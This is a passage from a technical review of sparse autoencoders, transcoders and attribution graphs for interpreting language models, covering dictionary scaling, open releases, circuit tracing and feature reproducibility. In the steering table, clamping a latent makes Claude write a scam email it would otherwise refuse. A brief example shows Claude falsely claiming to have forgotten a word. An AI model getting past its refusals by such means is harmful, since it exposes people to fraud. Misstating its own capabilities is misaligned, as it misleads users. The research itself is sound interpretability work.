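Naihin and Stambler argue that the ordinary dictionary wastes most of its latents on detecting length. Of its 64,450 live latents, 55,789 had no counterpart in the cosine dictionary, and 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors. They report that on those tokens the ordinary autoencoder's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs. This is hard to reconcile with the first row of the table, where the autoencoder explains 77% of the variance. If every reconstruction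 on those tokens were that long, the errors on that quarter alone would be many times the total variance. The classification results don't depend on the 9.5 figure, but the proposed mechanism needs a closer check.

Cosine scoring can also prevent dead latents. Without an auxiliary loss, weighted sums left 54% to 69% of latents dead on Gemma-2-2B, while cosine scores left at most 0.1% dead. On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, cosine scores reduced the share of dead latents only from 82.8% to 72.4%. The classification gain was smaller on Gemma-2-2B, at 3.4 points, and disappeared in the deep layers of models with LayerNorm, an older rescaling step. Naihin and Stambler did not test cosine scores with JumpReLU or Gated autoencoders.

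### Does better reconstruction give better latents?

The papers proposing replacements for L1 all reported better reconstruction at equal L0, but people didn't find the latents clearly easier to understand. In the Gated autoencoder study, raters judged 342 latents without knowing which type of autoencoder each came from, giving 0 points for "not interpretable", 1 for "maybe" and 2 for "yes". Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). In the JumpReLU study, five raters judged 405 latents and found Gated, TopK and JumpReLU about equally interpretable. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test the interpretability of BatchTopK latents, but expected them to resemble TopK latents.

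Gao and colleagues did find one improvement over L1 when they described latents by the short token patterns that activate them. The patterns for TopK latents covered more than 1.5 times as large a share of the latents' activations as the patterns for L1 latents, with only slightly more false alarms. Raising k improves reconstruction, and up to a point it also improved classifiers that used a single latent, but it made the latents harder to describe with token patterns.

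They also give an extreme case in which reconstruction and sparsity are both perfect but the dictionary is worthless. With an unlimited number of atoms, every possible activation could have its own atom, and k = 1 would be enough to reconstruct any input exactly. Such a dictionary would not show which parts different inputs have in common.

The cosine experiment shows a similar gap between measures in trained dictionaries. At the same sparsity and almost the same reconstruction error, single-latent classification accuracy differed by nearly 15 points. Interpretability scores were also close. When a language model judged whether descriptions of the latents predicted their activations, it rated 20.1% of the ordinary latents and 19.2% of the cosine latents with separate exponents as interpretable.

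## What did it take to train dictionaries on frontier models, and what did they contain?

The largest language model in the two main dictionary studies of 2023 had 410 million parameters, and nobody knew whether the method would work on far larger commercial models. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model. In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published one for GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced both, but these are still the best-documented dictionary training runs of their size.

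### The two runs

Templeton and colleagues took their activations from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so training a dictionary on it takes less compute. They chose the middle of the model because they expected it to contain abstract features. They also suspected that large models spread single features over several layers. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, which should recombine the parts of such a feature.

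The three autoencoders used a ReLU and an L1 penalty. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder on activations from a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a late layer with many features, but not one already specialized for predicting the next token. They trained 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, in pieces of text only 64 tokens long.

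| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, small | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, large | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI both counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. Anthropic's largest dictionary has twice as many latents as OpenAI's, but fewer live ones.

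A dictionary of this size does not fit on one graphics processor. Gao and colleagues split theirs into 512 parts, each holding about 32,000 latents. The parts have to exchange their largest values for every token, because the k largest values overall could all come from the same part. The team also wrote software that rebuilds an activation from only the atoms of the k active latents, and skips the inactive latents in most of the calculations that update the weights. Only the encoder's first pass has to compute every latent, so in theory this cuts computation by a factor approaching six. At the largest sizes, a simple implementation could be ten times slower than theirs.

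### Choosing the size in advance

Training a 34-million-latent dictionary several times to find good settings would take too much compute, so both groups trained many small dictionaries, fitted curves called scaling laws to the results, and extrapolated to larger sizes.

The compute needed for a training run is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. For each compute budget, Templeton and colleagues looked for the combination that gave the lowest training loss. As the budget grew, this loss fell roughly as a power law, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to decide how long to train the largest dictionary. Their method relies on training loss as a measure of quality, which they consider useful but imperfect.

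Gao and colleagues object to comparing dictionaries of different sizes this way, because a larger dictionary can more easily reach a low error whatever its latents are like. They also trained dictionaries until the error stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew as about the 0.65th power of the number of latents, so a dictionary 16 times as large needs about 6 times as many tokens and nearly 100 times as much computation. They note that this trend must eventually end, because each latent would get fewer examples to learn from as dictionaries grow.

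For dictionaries trained to convergence, they fitted a formula for the error as a function of the number of latents n and the number of active latents k:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. The table shows the formula's values for several sizes.

| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
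|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The values for 16 million latents are extrapolations, since Gao and colleagues ran out of computing time before their largest dictionary converged.

The second term of the formula doesn't contain n, so it sets a floor on the error that more latents can't lower. Gao and colleagues were surprised that the formula fitted much better with this floor than without it, because an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly. They suspect that activations contain some unstructured noise. When they trained dictionaries on random noise with 768 dimensions, the error fell only as n to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 activations with the same number of dimensions. A decline that slow is hard to distinguish from a floor over any range of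 dictionary sizes that one could train.

The error above the floor falls faster with n when k is larger: the exponent of n is −0.13 at k = 16 and −0.19 at k = 64. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports similar exponents, between −0.12 and −0.18, for vectors that summarize scientific abstracts, and these also became more negative as k increased. Gao and colleagues also found that, at a fixed k, autoencoders for larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error less.

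### What the GPT-4 dictionary lost

To find out how much the remaining error matters, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the reconstructions. GPT-4's predictions worsened to about the level of a language model trained with 10% as much computation.

The same result looks far better on an older measure, which sets the score to 0% when the activation is replaced with zeros and to 100% when it is left unchanged. The GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2%. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure because zeroing the residual stream destroys nearly everything the model has computed. For example, if the model's loss were normally 2 and rose to 12 with zeros, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.18 would score 98.2%, although an increase of 0.18 can make a language model much worse.

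### What the latents respond to

The best-known latent in the Claude dictionaries responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues ran the model on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In each language, this latent had a higher average activation than any other. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text.

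They studied another latent by testing one explanation after another. It was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program, and on the same mistake in C and Scheme. It wasn't active on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it doesn't detect typos in general. It was also active on division by zero and invalid function inputs, so it isn't limited to typos in code. They concluded that it represents a broad range of programming errors, though probably not all of them.

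A third latent responds to what code does. It is active on the name of a function that adds two numbers and on the name of a second function that calls the first. If the second function instead calls one that multiplies, the latent stays inactive.

Other latents respond to security vulnerabilities, flattery, secrecy, scam emails and biological weapons. The latent for backdoors in software also activates on pictures of hidden cameras. Templeton and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of such latents, since a model trained on a vast range of text has to represent lies to process text about them. They are more interested in when these latents activate. They also say they have not shown that any of them is useful for safety.

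The researchers chose all these examples because they were clear or interesting. For a fairer picture, they compared 100 random latents from the smallest dictionary with 100 random neurons, and the latents' activations were much easier to predict from a description. Most latents were also not just copies of neurons, since for 82% of those checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

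Gao and colleagues found latents in GPT-4 that respond to one concept in several languages, and others for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. To check for features they expected to find, they built 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and looked for the best single latent for each. The dictionary got better at these tasks during training, although they did not train it on the labels. But they also report that many GPT-4 latents are not yet specific to one thing when judged by a random sample of their activations instead of the strongest.

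### Turning latents up and down

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the latents affect what Claude writes by clamping them, or holding a latent at a chosen value whatever the input. Bricken and colleagues had done the same with the Arabic latent. The table lists some of the results, with clamped values given as multiples of the latent's highest observed activation.

| Latent | Clamped to | Effect on Claude's output |
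|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times | Claude describes itself as the bridge |
| Code error | 3 times | Claude predicts an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5 times | Claude predicts the output that faulty code would have had without the fault |
| Addition | 5 times | Claude says that a function that multiplies 1 by 2 returns 3 |
| Scam emails | 10 times | Claude writes a scam email that it would otherwise refuse to write |

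In another test, the user asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, although a transformer can't do this because the word stays in the text it processes. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers clamped this latent to twice its maximum activation, Claude repeated the word and explained that it could not forget it.

These effects match what the latents respond to, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were wrong. But the clamped values are several times higher than any that occur naturally, so the experiments show that these directions can control the output but provide less evidence about what the latents do at their usual strength.

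Templeton and colleagues also tested latents at normal strength by setting them to zero one at a time. They gave Claude a sentence to complete with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents that most favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany" stood for the expected intermediate steps: Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect.

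A list of the most active latents would not have revealed these steps, because the Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation and the California latent 97th. The researchers acknowledge picking a favourable example. For some other sentences, the most influential latents only reflected the wording of the input or the upcoming output.

### Which concepts were missing

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. To see what determines whether a concept has its own latent, they looked for latents representing 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

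Whether a concept had a latent depended most on how often it appeared in the training text. Common concepts nearly always had one, and rare concepts mostly did not. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. For a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens to have an even chance, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents, 80 times as many as the largest one had.

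They estimate that if each feature must appear in the data a fixed number of times for a dictionary to learn it, training data would have to grow in proportion to the number of features. This is steeper than the 0.65th power that Gao and colleagues measured, but the two don't necessarily conflict. The measured trend describes when the reconstruction error stops improving, which could happen before the dictionary has learned its rarest features.

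The frequency rule has two limitations. First, the dictionaries' training text closely resembled Claude's training text, so the experiment can't show whether a rare concept is missing because it appeared too rarely in the dictionary's training text or because Claude represents it less clearly. Second, a combination of latents can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

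Larger dictionaries also divided concepts that smaller ones already had, so some of their extra latents represented finer distinctions instead of new subjects. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the medium one and eleven in the largest.

Templeton and colleagues say that their list of features is incomplete, probably by orders of magnitude. They expect that finding all the features in every layer with their method would take much more computation than training Claude did, and they conclude that the field needs far more efficient algorithms.

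But more latents may not be enough, because dictionaries can also miss something common. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied how multilingual models choose the language of their output. In Google's small Gemma 3 4B model, adding one fixed direction to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt switched most translations to English. No set of latents from Google's dictionaries reproduced the effect. If a latent is missing, rarity can't be the reason, because English is the most common language in the training data of such models. Qian and Scherrer note that tests using latents can't detect anything the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so the signal may lie in the reconstruction error.

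### Labels written by another model

Nobody can read through millions of latents, so researchers have a language model label them. They usually still follow the procedure from the 2023 studies, in which a second model uses each description to predict the latent's activations, and the description's score is how well those predictions correlate with the actual activations. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, uses GPT-4o to write the descriptions and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini to make the predictions.

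Templeton and colleagues tested the descriptions more directly by asking Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, to rate how well a latent's description matched a text on which it was active. Ratings ran from 0, for a description unrelated to the text, to 3, for one that cleanly matched the active words. Claude rated about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Strong activations nearly all matched the description, while weak ones often matched only loosely. For instance, the bridge latent was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

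This test can't detect a label that is too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word *stop*" fits every text that activates it. Suppose the word occurs 1,000 times in some body of text, including 50 times in these phrases. The label covers all 50 activations, so its recall is 100%, but the latent is active on only 5% of the word's occurrences, so the label's precision is 5%. The rating from 0 to 3 uses only texts on which the latent is active, so it leaves out the other 950 occurrences. The correlation score includes some inactive text, but a random sample will seldom contain "stop". Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble measuring how reliably a latent responds to everything its label describes.

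Larger dictionaries make the problem worse, because their latents are more specific and a broad label is wrong more often. Measuring precision with a model like GPT-4 would require predictions on a huge amount of text. Gao and colleagues therefore used labels that a simple program can check. For each latent, the program starts with a text that activates the latent and finds the shortest ending that still activates it. It then tests which tokens in that ending can be replaced without losing the activation. One pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had 0.06 and 0.05. This method takes little compute, but it can't describe an idea that people express in many different words.

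They also tested all of a dictionary's labels together. They calculated each latent's activation from its pattern alone, rebuilt GPT-2's activations from these values, and measured how well GPT-2 then predicted text. Its predictions were better than those possible from pairs of neighbouring words alone, and they improved with larger dictionaries and smaller k. This test penalizes labels that are too broad or too narrow, and it gives more weight to latents that have more effect on the model's predictions.

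### Dictionaries that anyone can use

Outsiders can look at examples of what activates the GPT-4 and Claude latents, but they can't run the dictionaries on new text because they can't access the models' activations. OpenAI did release its dictionaries for GPT-2 Small. Research outside the companies depends mainly on dictionaries for open models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Release | Language models | Layers | Latents per dictionary | Sparsity method |
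|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2, from 2B to 27B | All for 2B and 9B, some for 27B | 16,384 to about 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | All | 32,768 and 131,072 | TopK |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, up to 27B | All | 16,384 to about 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | 32,768 to 131,072 | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | All for 1.7B and 4B, first nine for 8B | 16,000 and 65,000 for 1.7B | JumpReLU |

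Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope was the first large open collection of sparse autoencoders. It covers the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP modules, so researchers can follow a computation through the layers. Llama Scope did the same for a Meta model. In December 2025, Gemma Scope 2 extended the approach to Gemma 3 and added transcoders, which predict a module's output from its input.

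*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Deng and co-authors, covers the residual stream of seven Alibaba models. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The release includes dictionaries for these two with 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, compared with 16 times for the other five.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), also at Alibaba, trained dictionaries on instruction-following versions of Qwen3 in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. All but one of the models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models, which have only learned to continue text. The difference matters for behaviour that comes from later training, such as refusing harmful requests. He, Wang and colleagues used their latents to make Qwen3 refuse. They announced their dictionaries in June 2026 and promised to publish them in the following months.

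They also found that reconstruction error can be a poor guide to a dictionary's effect on the model. Doubling the target number of active latents from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained in Qwen3-1.7B, but generally brought the model's predictions closer to normal. For attention outputs, the larger dictionary preserved the predictions less reliably than the smaller one at the same sparsity.

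Published error figures for different releases are hard to compare because the developers prepare the activations differently. In most layers of GPT-2 Small, the first token's activation is more than ten times as long as the others, so it can contribute over 100 times as much to a squared error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tested 44 released dictionaries on the same text, reports that Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leave out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, while *Qwen-Scope* removes unusually long activations without specifying the limit. For dictionaries with 16,384 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 22.6% of the variance was unexplained with 38 active latents and 18.6% with 76.

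### The largest runs, and what remains unpublished

The largest documented dictionary for a single layer still appears to be Anthropic's from 2024, with 34 million latents, or OpenAI's if one counts only live latents. Later open releases have much smaller dictionaries for each layer. The 544 dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* have about 37 million latents in total, slightly more than Anthropic's largest one. Since 2024, researchers have focused on covering more models and layers. Companies may have trained larger dictionaries on newer models without publishing them.

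The amount of compute used for the two 2024 runs is not public either. Anthropic kept the size of Claude 3 Sonnet secret and left the units off some plots, for safety and competitive reasons. OpenAI published the number of latents and training tokens, but not the number of entries in GPT-4's activation vectors. The encoder had to compute 16 million weighted sums for each of 40 billion tokens, or 6.4 × 10¹⁷ in total, and the compute needed for each sum depends on the number of entries.

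## Should a dictionary reproduce activations or the model's computation?

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model. It can show that a latent for Texas is active in a middle layer, but not which earlier latents activated it. Separate dictionaries for each layer also repeat one another, because the residual stream carries the same information through many layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) adds that in many models the stream grows from layer to layer, so older information fades unless later layers strengthen it. The same feature can then need an atom in every layer's dictionary.

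Researchers responded by changing what the dictionary has to reproduce. The table compares three new objectives with the standard one. Here x is an activation, y is the output of an MLP block, hats mark reconstructions, and a superscript l is the layer number.

| Method | Error term | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | ‖x − x̂‖² | λ Σ aᵢ |
| Transcoder | ‖y − ŷ‖² | λ Σ aᵢ |
| Crosscoder | Σₗ ‖xˡ − x̂ˡ‖² | λ Σ aᵢ · (total length of latent i's atoms) |
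| Cross-layer transcoder | Σₗ ‖yˡ − ŷˡ‖² | λ Σ tanh(c · aᵢ · length of latent i's atoms, joined end to end) |

### Transcoders

Suppose one dictionary describes the input to an MLP block and another describes its output. A latent in the first affects a latent in the second through the block's neurons. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(p + q − 2), where p and q are the strengths of two input latents. If p is 1 and q is 0, a small change in p has no effect. If q is 2 instead, the same change passes through in full. The measured connection is 0 on one text and 1 on another, and neither number describes the block in general. Real latents usually involve many neurons, each with its own threshold.

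Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this problem by training a dictionary to replace the block. A transcoder's encoder reads the block's input, and its decoder has to produce the block's output. It is in effect a much wider MLP block with few active units. Between transcoders in two layers, the contribution of an earlier latent i to a later latent j at the same token is

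aᵢ · (dᵢ · wⱼ)

where dᵢ is the earlier latent's atom and wⱼ holds the later latent's encoder weights. Only aᵢ depends on the text. If dᵢ · wⱼ is 0.5 and the earlier latent has a strength of 3, it adds 1.5 to the later latent's weighted sum, whatever else is active.

The fixed part can be informative without any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one latent's encoder weights by the embedding of every token in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary. The highest scores included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent probably detects Eastern European surnames. They also tried to work out what latents in a later layer respond to without reading the texts that activated them. For one latent, the strongest contributions came from earlier latents for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations, and confirmed this by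 reading the texts.

But the fixed connections are not always meaningful. Ameisen and colleagues found large connections between latents that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Such connections probably never affect the model, so researchers still need data to know which connections matter.

Latents trained on the new target seem about as easy to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder on Pythia-410M, without knowing which was which. They judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the autoencoder latents interpretable. At equal sparsity, transcoders also preserved the predictions of three small models at least as well as autoencoders did, although they had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

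Paulo and co-authors proposed a variant in 2025, the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map of the input to the output:

ŷ = Da + b + Sx

The error term is still ‖y − ŷ‖². The matrix S can model the linear part of the block's behaviour, leaving the latents to model the rest. However, the part that passes through S has no latents that a person could label.

### Sharing latents between layers

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It computes a single code from the activations of several layers and reconstructs all of those activations from it. Each latent has one atom per layer, so a feature that persists through ten layers can take one latent instead of ten.

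A crosscoder can also be trained on two models that read the same text, such as a model before and after further training. If a latent's atom is long in one model and close to zero in the other, the latent may stand for something that only one of them represents. But a crosscoder still takes in the same activations it rebuilds, so it removes duplicate latents without explaining how the model computed those activations.

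A cross-layer transcoder combines both ideas. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction for layer l adds up what the latents of all layers k up to l write there:

ŷˡ = Σₖ Dᵏ⁻ˡ aᵏ

where Dᵏ⁻ˡ holds the atoms with which layer k's latents write to layer l. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU and the tanh penalty in the table. Since tanh is 0.46 at 0.5, 0.96 at 2 and 0.999 at 4, making a strong activation stronger costs almost nothing, and the penalty comes close to counting active latents.

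The dictionaries had up to 10 million latents across all layers for an 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The largest dictionary for the research model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 latents active per token. The largest for Haiku had an average error of about 21.7%, with 235 active per token.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write to many layers, shorten the chains a researcher has to follow. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders in each layer gave a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaced all of these with latents in the first layer.

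### Tracing 36 + 59

To explain one output, Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph. They run the model on a prompt, replace its MLP blocks with the transcoder, and add back each reconstruction error as a constant so that the result matches the original exactly. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the rescaling of the residual stream. Each latent's weighted sum then splits into contributions from earlier latents, input tokens and error terms, and these contributions are the edges of the graph. Removing the least influential nodes typically shrinks the graph tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

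When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", the graph has parallel routes:

1. Latents at the two numbers represent their last digits, 6 and 9, and their approximate sizes.
2. At the equals sign, one group of latents responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other latents combine the approximate sizes.
3. The first route leads to latents for sums ending in 5, and the others to latents for sums near 92.
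4. Together they activate latents for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

The combinations in the second step are necessary because no latent can detect "the total is 5" directly from the separate numbers. A latent takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so its sums for 1+4 and 2+3 must add up to the same total as its sums for 1+3 and 2+4. With a threshold of zero, a latent that is active on both 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore also be active on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, neither of which totals 5.

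The researchers then reversed the sign of groups of latents in the real model. Reversing the latents for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the approximate size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. That answer fits 9 + 9 = 18 with the original tens digit, but reversing the latents for the final 9 gave 91, where 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

### What the graphs leave out

Since May 2025, anyone has been able to make these graphs for popular open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that they only partially reveal a model's steps. A stricter test is to run the transcoder in place of every MLP block without adding the errors back. With this replacement, the 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy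 cases don't inflate this figure. The match rate was lower with a separate transcoder for each layer.

In the graphs, the errors appear as nodes with no inputs, so tracing stops there. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input tokens, compared with 37% for separate transcoders. The share can be far lower on unusual text. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Claude refused, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

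The graphs also omit why attention moves information between tokens, though they include the information it moves. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to latents active just after the letter B in the question. It did not show how the model had picked out 1945, because that choice happens in the attention patterns. The researchers report many cases in which this omission makes the graphs essentially useless.

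The graphs also show only active latents. In Claude, latents for familiar names switch off the latents for being unable to answer. An explanation of why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore has to include why the "can't answer" latents are inactive, but the graph leaves them out by default.

### Does the substitute work the same way?

Even a transcoder with no error on its training text could compute the right outputs through different steps than the model uses. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders contained a loop in which Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent and the two kinds then strengthened each other. The cross-layer transcoder had no such loop. If the model has one, the cross-layer transcoder's shorter explanation is wrong about how the model works.

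Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing latents and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. They acknowledge that some agreement is nearly guaranteed. With attention fixed, changing one latent must affect the next roughly as the edge between them predicts, because they calculated the edge from the same weights. Effects further along the chain are the informative part of the test. They usually changed several latents at once and chose the range of layers with the largest effect.

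Two broader tests don't rely on selected examples. The first removed every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The predicted influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The second made the same change in the original model and in the error-corrected substitute. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries matched the original model's response slightly less well, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs better. So the graphs predict effects reasonably well over a few layers but poorly over many, and lower reconstruction error isn't enough to fix that.

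### Do circuits need a dictionary?

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption behind all of this, that neurons are too tangled to trace directly. (This is Aryaman Arora, not the Arora of the word-vector studies.) They tested how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They ranked the model's units by their effect on the choice between the singular and plural verb, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average values. If the kept units form a good circuit, the model keeps its preference between the two verbs, and it should lose that preference when those units are removed instead.

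Earlier comparisons had used the numbers in an MLP block's output as the neurons. Each of these numbers mixes all the block's hidden units, and no activation function acts on it separately. Switching to hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of ranking the units closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect results. Using neurons also requires no dictionary training and leaves no reconstruction error.

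Arora and colleagues also repeated a study from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which used a cross-layer transcoder on Claude. The model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora's team found 257 influential neurons in the chat version of Llama and picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups matching those of the earlier study, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When the team suppressed the Texas group, the model named another state's capital.

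Other results favour dictionaries. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. In one MLP block, a handful of transcoder latents recovered most of the performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. But the researchers ranked units by how much their activity varied, not by their effect on the answer, and set the rest to zero instead of to their averages. Better choices might have improved the neurons' performance.

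Ameisen and colleagues also found that neurons did much worse than transcoders after they set every neuron below a threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the relevant comparison would keep the tracing method and change only the units. Their own main benchmark doesn't settle the question either, because it compares neurons with sparse autoencoders, not transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had expected graphs of raw neurons to be useful.

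A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. In the Dallas example, one neuron in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand, already knowing which steps the earlier study had found, and left 234 other influential neurons out of their explanation.

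## Are the learned features the model's own?

If a language model is built from the features in a dictionary, training the autoencoder again from different random weights should give the same latents. A larger dictionary should contain the features of a smaller one and add new ones. On artificial data with known parts, training should recover those parts. The usual scores should drop when there is nothing to find, for example when the atoms or the language model's own weights are random.

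Failing these tests is stronger evidence than passing them, because a dictionary could pass some of them for the wrong reason. For example, two training runs can produce matching features that are wrong in the same way.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed.

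Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the atoms. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, the figure was 30%.

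A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so even shared latents can point in noticeably different directions. The threshold is still far above chance, because the closest of 32,768 random directions in this model's 768 dimensions will typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given atom.

Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it activates, yet the most similar latent in a second run had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10. So a single run misses features that another run would find.

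More latents and more active latents both reduced the overlap between runs, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK ones. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2, but they used L1 and smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space but should not be read as a complete list of the features the model uses.

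### Which latents come back?

Comparing two runs shows only whether a latent has a match, not how often it reappears. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent reappeared, again counting a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. The average was about 75%. They call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. The table shows the shares of stable and unstable latents for different types of autoencoder, each with 16,384 latents.

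| Type | Active latents | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 52.3% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |

The L1 autoencoder, which newer methods replaced because it reconstructed poorly, is the most repeatable. JumpReLU reconstructs almost as well as TopK and has about a third as many unstable latents. Training a TopK autoencoder for longer reduced the share of unstable latents, which levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

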